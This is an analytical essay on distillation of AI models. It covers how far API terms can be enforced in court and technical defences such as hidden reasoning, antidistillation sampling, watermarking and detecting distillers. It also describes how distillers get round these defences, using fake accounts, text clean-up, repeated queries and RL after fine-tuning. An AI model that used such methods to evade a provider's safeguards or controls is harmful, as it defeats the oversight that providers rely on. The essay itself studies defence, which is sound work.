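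As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". This is broader than OpenAI's clause in one way, because it covers any use of Claude to build any competing product. Customers also may not help anyone else do so. Anthropic can approve exceptions, though the wording is ambiguous and may allow this only for reselling Claude.

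Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the API to "develop models that compete with the Services" or trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) had a broader ban on developing any machine learning models, which, read literally, included spam filters. The narrower ban was still in place in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

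None of these clauses makes clear what counts as competing. Suppose a shop trains a small model on Claude's handling of refund requests and then stops paying for Claude. The shop doesn't sell AI, but its model has replaced an Anthropic product. If the shop had used GPT to train a model that only sorts requests by type, OpenAI's first exception would cover it. A model that writes to customers would fall outside that exception, so the shop would have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI.

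OpenAI and Anthropic both state that the customer owns the output, and Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally claim no ownership of what their models generate. The customer is still not allowed to train a rival model on that output, and this combination of ownership and restriction causes many of the legal problems below.

Open-weight teachers come with far fewer restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allows people to distil it. Meta has attached more conditions to its Llama models, including limits on competing uses and rules for naming derivatives. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such conditions have much legal force. A licensor enforces an open licence by threatening to withdraw permission to copy copyrighted material, but copyright may not protect a model's weights at all, because an automatic training process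 produces them.

### Suing for breach of contract

McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback. McCabe describes contracts as a workaround for deciding who gets that learning. US courts usually enforce online contracts if the customer clicked to accept them, which everyone must do to open a Claude account.

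The provider still has to show who accepted its terms. This is much easier when the parties know each other, as in a dispute between two legal research companies. Fastcase licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, and later sued, alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a rival product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Alexi denied any breach, but nobody had to work out who had signed the licence or received the data. Anthropic, by contrast, would have to connect some 24,000 accounts, opened under false names, to particular companies. Some of the traffic came through resellers, and a company that buys access from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

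Anthropic's terms also limit the damages it could win. They exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. SERA's developers estimated that 16,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cost $8,400. If a customer bought only those, trained a competing agent on them and lost in court, the cap would limit the damages to another $8,400. Anthropic could argue that the cap doesn't protect a customer who committed fraud, since it applies only as far as the law permits. It could also ask for an injunction, which the terms don't restrict.

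OpenAI's agreement suits this kind of case better because it lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions. The agreement's liability cap also does not apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include distillation through false accounts.

To prove a loss, the provider would have to show that it lost business to the student model and that its own outputs were the reason, since the distiller or someone else paid for the queries. Nobody has yet shown this publicly for any Chinese model.

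A claim for damages would normally go to a private arbitrator, in San Francisco if the customer is outside Europe. China has joined the New York Convention, under which its courts should normally enforce foreign arbitration awards, so an award against a Chinese company would have some value. An American injunction ordering that company to withdraw a model would be much harder to enforce in China.

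### When copyright law overrides a contract

A provider's claim could still fail even if it can identify the defendant and prove a loss, because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, but federal copyright law determines which works people may copy freely, and a state may not enforce a contract that amounts to a private copyright.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is the most worrying case for providers. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. X didn't own its users' posts, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and relied on its terms of use and other state-law claims. Judge William Alsup, in California, held that copyright law preempted the claims over copying and selling the data. He reasoned that X was trying to exclude others from the posts, a right its users had not given it.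 Enforcing the terms would also have removed the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and restricted material such as user names and likes that Congress had left free for everyone.

Henderson and Lemley think all of this applies to a ban on training competitors. The provider doesn't own the output, has told customers that they own it, and would deny them the fair use defence it relies on for its own training. They also point to a 2022 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court threw out its contract claim.

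Many other courts would side with the provider. They follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a customer bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence in the box prohibited commercial use. Copyright doesn't protect telephone listings, but the appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright and contract are not equivalent, because copyright restricts everybody while a contract restricts only the people who made it. The facts are close to distillation, since the buyer competed with the seller by using unprotected text in a way the licence prohibited.

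A court is probably more likely to enforce an API contract than X's terms. Anyone could read the posts on X, whereas API customers open an account and pay. Alsup also distinguished X's terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate. API terms fall between the two, since they are standard forms but the customers are mostly businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for most customers, but that doesn't settle the question. One survey of the case law lists the federal appeals court for California among those that follow *ProCD*, while Henderson and Lemley think the court may be moving away from that case. Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges because it came from a trial court, and an arbitrator's decision would set no precedent.

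The ban on competing is a separate weakness in API terms. A company may generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal only if the customer won't compete. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, and courts disagree on whether a contract can prohibit it.

Providers may not want to win a lawsuit over their API terms, because they collect training text from websites, some of which forbid this in their own terms. A ruling that such terms are enforceable would help those websites sue AI companies, while a provider's loss would strengthen Alsup's approach. Henderson and Lemley suggest that similar reasons explain why Google has taken no action against the AI companies that reportedly scrape YouTube.

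### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

Copyright would avoid the problem of finding out who accepted the terms, because it binds everyone. But in the United States it protects only works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that Stephen Thaler could not register an image made by his AI system with the system named as its author. Karim (2026) notes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, and concludes that training on output that copyright does not protect is not infringement, at least under traditional doctrine.

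If a person's prompts and edits contributed enough for the output to be copyrighted, the customer would be the author. Anthropic transfers its rights in the output only to customers who comply with its terms, so a distiller may not receive them, but Anthropic probably has no rights to transfer. The student also mostly learns how the teacher behaves, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court refused to protect the menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

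In September 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's text, Westlaw's summaries of points in court decisions. The ruling probably doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic, because fair use only matters once there is a copyright to infringe. Westlaw's owner had a copyright to enforce because human editors had written the summaries. A provider suing over its model's answers would probably fail to show that it had a copyright in them.

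The ruling could hurt the providers more than it helps them. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case. It also reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI lawsuits. The authors and publishers suing AI companies have human-written text, which a provider suing a distiller would lack.

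### Trade secrets and computer access

A trade secret claim depends partly on how the distiller gained access. US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a trade secret, so false accounts would help a provider's case. Identifying the secret is harder, because the provider can't easily call answers secret when it sells them to anyone with an account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts add to this difficulty by defining the output as the customer's confidential information.

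Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for trade secret protection, since providers try to keep them secret. But the reasoning that DeepSeek allegedly had Claude reconstruct may not match the hidden traces, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek obtained the secret.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. For years some courts applied it to people who merely broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are allowed to use a computer system exceed their access only if they enter a part of it that is closed to them. On this basis, Henderson and Lemley conclude that misusing a service one may lawfully use is not hacking.

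That argument is convincing for a paying customer who trains a model on the side, but less so for the 2026 campaigns. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court for California held that a company violated the act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban is in a similar position. The decision predates *Van Buren*, so a provider could not be sure of winning, but this may be its best claim against a company it has already banned.

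Another federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids getting around technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. A ruling in OpenAI's favour has made the act harder to use in disputes of this kind. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. The judge held that this did not violate the act (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A login page is a much more serious barrier than robots.txt, but the act would still apply only if the page protected a copyrighted work.

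Finally, a provider could claim that the distiller interfered with its computers. In California, such a claim requires actual harm to the machines or to the provider's rights in them. A court allowed X to pursue one against Bright Data after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's affiliates averaged about seven a second over 45 days, which is unlikely to have strained Anthropic's servers.

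### Who follows the rules

API terms that may be unenforceable can still influence companies that care about their reputation or want to keep their accounts. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be an example. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rival models in 2023, long before the US government threatened sanctions. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, attributes this to The Information, a technology news site, and adds that ByteDance is the only major Chinese lab Anthropic has not accused of distillation. Several smaller rivals that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance.

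In December 2023, The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. OpenAI may not have acted on principle alone. ByteDance said it had removed the GPT-generated data from its training set around the middle of that year. It is impossible to tell how much the suspension slowed ByteDance down, since its models could have fallen behind for other reasons.

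American university teams, such as those behind Alpaca and SWE-smith, have been open about training on the outputs of closed models, while companies have been more guarded. Henderson and Lemley mention a 2023 news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company was training on OpenAI's outputs. Google denied that it had trained its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT data.

An American company can also lawfully train on data from a Chinese open-weight model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. This is an investor's account, not the lab's. If it is correct, an American lab trained its model on data from a Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude.

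### From Claude to somebody else's student

Nobody has shown publicly that Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude. Suppose for the sake of argument that it did. Claude's influence would then have reached Inkling in three steps:

1. Moonshot opens accounts, accepts Anthropic's terms and collects Claude's answers. The contract binds Moonshot, and Anthropic has a claim against it, with all the difficulties described above.
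2. Moonshot trains Kimi K2.5 on the answers and publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them deals with Moonshot and its licence.
3. Thinking Machines has Kimi write training examples and trains Inkling on them. It has made no agreement with Anthropic about Kimi's text.

Anthropic's contract binds the party at the first step but not the one at the third, because receiving the text or the weights doesn't make someone a party to the contract. Even if Thinking Machines had a Claude account, the contract probably wouldn't cover its use of Kimi, because Anthropic restricts what customers do with its services, and running Kimi doesn't involve them. OpenAI's terms lead to the same result, since the ban covers only output produced from the customer's own input, and the agreement expressly excludes responses generated for other users.

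The answer might change if the third party had arranged the breach, for instance by paying someone else to query Claude, but a company that only downloads a public model hasn't done that. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's terms bound the users who posted the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, but probably not the developers who found them online.

Sequoia Capital complains that Western developers can legally learn from American frontier models only by this indirect route, after a Chinese company has allegedly broken the rules. It suggests that frontier companies sell training rights to verified customers, perhaps for older models and with usage limits and audits. Sequoia invests in startups, so it would benefit if they got cheaper access. But the proposal addresses a flaw in the current terms, which restrain law-abiding companies far more than those willing to use false accounts.

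### The fairness objection

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. In court, AI companies defend this as fair use. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley, who see "a certain hypocrisy" in then forbidding others to do the same.

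Anthropic responds that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. It compares its rule to those of other software companies that don't want customers to undermine their products. A provider can also argue that distillers accepted a contract, while most people who put text on the web never made an agreement with an AI company.

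The investment argument is weak on its own, because newspapers and authors also invested in the text that AI companies used, and some now face competition from chatbots. The contract argument is better, but many websites have terms too, and AI companies have not always respected them.

The providers have a much stronger case when they object to deception. The accused companies allegedly lied to get access, which someone reading a public website doesn't do. A legislature could punish that lying without giving AI companies control over everything their models write. Henderson and Lemley would also rather see uses of AI restricted by statute than by private terms, and they advise developers to rely more on technical measures in the meantime.

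## Technical defences against distillation

A provider that can't count on the courts can still control what its models output and who can use them. It can hide part of the reasoning, alter the text so that a student model learns less from it, watermark the text to identify models later trained on it, or look for distillers among its customers. All of these defences also affect honest customers, because an answer that helps a person is usually a good training example too.

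### Showing less of the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary of a reasoning model's thinking and withhold the full text. Summaries also shorten the wait for an answer, but a customer who sees only a summary can't fully check how the model reached its conclusion. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes another restriction in recent Claude models, which don't let customers write the opening words of a reply.

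The tests on Llama-3.2-3B in *The Distillation Game* (May 2026) allow a rough comparison of what a student model learns from each kind of text.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash | 52–55% | 12–16% |
| Full traces from an open 7B model | About 57% | 15.2% |

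The paper calls the commercial models' text "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another, but it was presumably summaries, because these providers hide the raw reasoning. On GSM8K, the student learned nearly as much from this text as from an open model's complete reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers differ, and the paper ranks full traces above summaries and summaries above bare answers. Still, distillation on GSM8K seems to become much less effective only when the reasoning is removed entirely.

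Even the remaining advantage of full traces may disappear after RL. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence straight after SFT, whereas a serious distiller would go on to RL. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on a teacher's full traces and another on approximate traces that a weak model had filled in from summaries. The second copy did worse before RL. After RL, the two scored about the same on the harder math problems, and both beat a copy that had skipped distillation. Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results.

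They argue that the copied reasoning can help even if it isn't faithful, because it gets the student to try approaches it would otherwise almost never try, and RL then strengthens the ones that work. The students in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters and did only mathematics, so the finding may not apply to large models or to agents. Javaheri and colleagues still see some use for summaries, which keep memorised passwords from leaking and give a distiller extra work.

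### Altering the text so that it teaches less

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to leave a model's reasoning visible but make it poor training material. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the method steers it towards those that would most harm a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Ideally, it would train the proxy on each possible next token and see how much worse the proxy became at some chosen test. That would take a trial training step for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a single one. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They work out once which change to the proxy's parameters would raise its error on the test fastest, apply a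 tiny amount of that change to a second copy, and compare the two copies:

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, g for the damaging direction and ε for a small number. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token pushes the proxy towards the damage. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

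exp(log p_T(token)/τ + λ · Δ(token))

where p_T is the teacher's normal probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ = 1 and the teacher has two candidate words, at 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second word's probability rises to 64%.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the defence could leave the student worse than before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Making the teacher's word choice more random could harm the student as much, but it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Without any defence, the same teacher solves about 87% of the problems, and few customers would accept a drop from 87% to 70%.

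The protection also depends on the distiller being rather careless. Libon and colleagues found that a simple clean-up of the collected text raised the student back above its starting point wherever the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Asking questions more than once recovered much of what was still missing. A provider can't easily forbid repeated questions, because honest customers will also ask again when they get a garbled answer.

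### A contest with a distiller who adapts

*The Distillation Game* builds this kind of response into the test. It treats the provider and the distiller as players in a game. Let v(x, y) be how much a student gains from training on answer y to question x. The provider chooses a model to release, π_rel, that stays close to its original model, π_ref. The distiller then chooses which of the released answers to emphasise, which gives a training mix π_eff. The contest is

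min over π_rel of [max over π_eff of E[v(x, y)]], with y drawn from π_eff

A limit on KL divergence constrains both the provider and the distiller. The provider can't move far from its original model without giving customers worse answers, and the distiller can only reweight answers it has received.

For a given v, the provider's best response has a simple form:

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

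The more an answer would teach, the rarer it becomes. Antidistillation sampling is roughly this rule with v estimated from the proxy's gradients, which is slow. The paper proposes a cheaper estimate, log π_ref − log π_S, where π_S is the proxy's probability. An answer that is likely under the teacher and unlikely under the proxy probably contains something the proxy hasn't learned. Putting this estimate into the rule gives the paper's own defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which works token by token:

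p(token) ∝ p_T(token)^(1−γ) · p_S(token)^γ

In effect, the provider blends the word probabilities of its own model, the teacher, with those of a weaker proxy model. Suppose there are two candidate words, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 80% while the proxy gives it 20%. With γ = 0.65, the first word's probability drops to about 40%.

The paper then trained two kinds of student on the defended traces. A passive student gives every trace equal weight, while an adaptive one gives more weight to the traces that help it most.

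| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

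On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears very effective against the passive student, lowering the teacher's score by 5 points and the student's by 23. Against the adaptive student, it lowers both scores by about 5 points, so honest customers lose as much as the distiller. PoE does slightly better, lowering the teacher's score by 6 points and the student's by 7, and it runs much faster. On MATH, both defences lower the teacher's score by less than 2 points, but they also lower the adaptive student's by only about 2.

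Even these figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the adaptive student only reweighted the traces it had. It didn't choose its questions, query the teacher again or train further with RL. Javaheri and colleagues added RL after antidistillation sampling, using a smaller student. At settings where the teacher lost 10% or 30% of its accuracy, the student then performed about as well as one trained on unaltered traces.

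Customers can also lose readable reasoning, which accuracy doesn't measure. In one of the paper's examples, the trace from antidistillation sampling contains a long run of the word "raid" in response to a question about empty seats on a plane. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, gave high marks for checkable reasoning to more traces from PoE than from antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to calibration. When the team replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half the size and left the method's strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy collapsed to 21%.

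Other defences rewrite the trace after the model has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports lowering a student's accuracy to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about the same. On GSM8K, its student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose slightly. *The Distillation Game* examined the GSM8K training data that came with the method and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. This suggests that the rewriting works mostly by deleting the reasoning, which a provider could simply hide instead.

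*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to keep the information a human reader needs in a reasoning trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace to make the defence harder to notice. According to Libon and colleagues, researchers have tested both methods only against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) also starts from the problem that unnatural traces are harder to imitate but less useful to legitimate users.

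### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider can also watermark its model's outputs and try to prove distillation afterwards. In a red-and-green-list watermark, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a red list and a green list at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone who has the rule can detect it by counting green tokens. With an even split, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 560 would be very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference, so the provider can prompt the student and count the green tokens in its answers.

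*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a proxy student to design the mark. In tests on math, conversation and short programs, this method gave a better trade-off than the red-and-green list between the quality of the teacher's text and the strength of the mark in the student. The tests took into account that a provider doesn't know exactly what the distiller trained on.

Marking a model's outputs has little effect on honest customers, but it doesn't prevent distillation. Javaheri and colleagues warn that paraphrasing often destroys subtle patterns in text. A mark also shows only that a student model learned from the text, not how its developer obtained it. For example, a mark could not easily rule out DeepSeek's explanation that the OpenAI answers in its training data came from public web pages. Even so, a reliable mark would help a provider in court.

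### Watching for distillers

Anthropic has built classifiers that look for typical distillation prompts, including requests to write out reasoning, and tools that look for accounts acting together. Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists other signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, or a subscription with far more traffic than expected for its price. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread across all of them may look ordinary to each one.

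Detection can also work against a distiller who uses Claude to grade a student model's attempts. The other defences do little against this use, because a grade contains almost no reasoning to hide, and altering it would make it useless to honest customers too.

So far, though, providers seem to have caught most campaigns only after the fact. Javaheri and colleagues think stopping them in real time would be valuable but difficult, because distillers spread related requests over many accounts and locations. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

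Closer monitoring also affects legitimate users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups because fraudsters most often used those routes, so genuine applicants now face the same checks. Detecting distillation across many requests also requires stored records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, says Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It gives cyberattacks and bioweapons as the main reasons, but the same records could help expose distillation. Customers whose agreements now prevent Anthropic from storing their data would have to give up that protection.

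A provider can also refuse all queries on a subject. Claude Fable 5 does this for cybersecurity, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve its own model's cyber skills. This may be worthwhile for one dangerous field, but a provider can't do the same for programming, because many customers pay for it.

### Altering answers for suspects

The advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Most customers would still get the normal model, and a distiller who didn't notice would waste money on bad data, whereas a banned distiller knows to open another account. But the agencies also report that distillers check the quality of the data they collect for signs of countermeasures. The alteration therefore has to be small enough to escape those checks and large enough to harm a student model. No published method has achieved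 both against a distiller who adapts.

Anthropic may already have tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code showing that the API could silently add fake tool definitions to the model's instructions. Presumably, a student model trained on recordings of such sessions would learn about tools that don't exist, while ordinary users would notice nothing.

Altering the answers sent to suspected distillers is riskier, because some suspects will be innocent. Suppose that distillers hold 25,000 of a provider's accounts and honest customers hold 5 million. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the honest customers would flag 23,750 distilling accounts and 25,000 honest ones, so more than half of the accounts getting altered answers would belong to honest customers. These would probably include many heavy users with repetitive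 requests, such as a laboratory running evaluations or a company running hundreds of agents.

A customer whose account is suspended knows about it and can appeal, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may put faulty code into a product without ever learning why it failed. It would be safer to limit the alterations to ones that do little damage if the suspicion is wrong, such as a shorter summary or a fingerprint. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that don't degrade the experience of legitimate customers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also stresses that the Forum does not want to discourage legitimate use.

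### Why agents are hard to protect

A customer can use the answer to a math problem without the reasoning trace, but a coding agent is useless without working commands. If the provider altered a command to spoil it as training data for a student model, it would also spoil it for the customer. Commands are also hard to watermark, since there is often only one correct way to write them.

For Fable 5, according to the blog, Anthropic uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rewrite passages of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls as shorter paraphrases. The company tested these summaries by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. With the defences in place, the fine-tuned models improved clearly less on agentic coding and cyber tasks, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

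The coding result fits SERA's experiment, in which the student's score fell by 18 points when the team removed the teacher's reasoning. But Javaheri and colleagues list Anthropic's test among those that stopped before RL, and methods such as π-Distill can train a student from a teacher's actions alone. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack also favours the defence, because it requires roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, whereas SERA's student gained nine points from 400 trajectories. A few hundred agent runs would be hard to tell apart from a small company's normal work.

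To hide the actions too, a provider would have to run the whole agent on its own machines and return only the finished result. Customers would then have to hand over their code, and they could no longer check each command before it ran.
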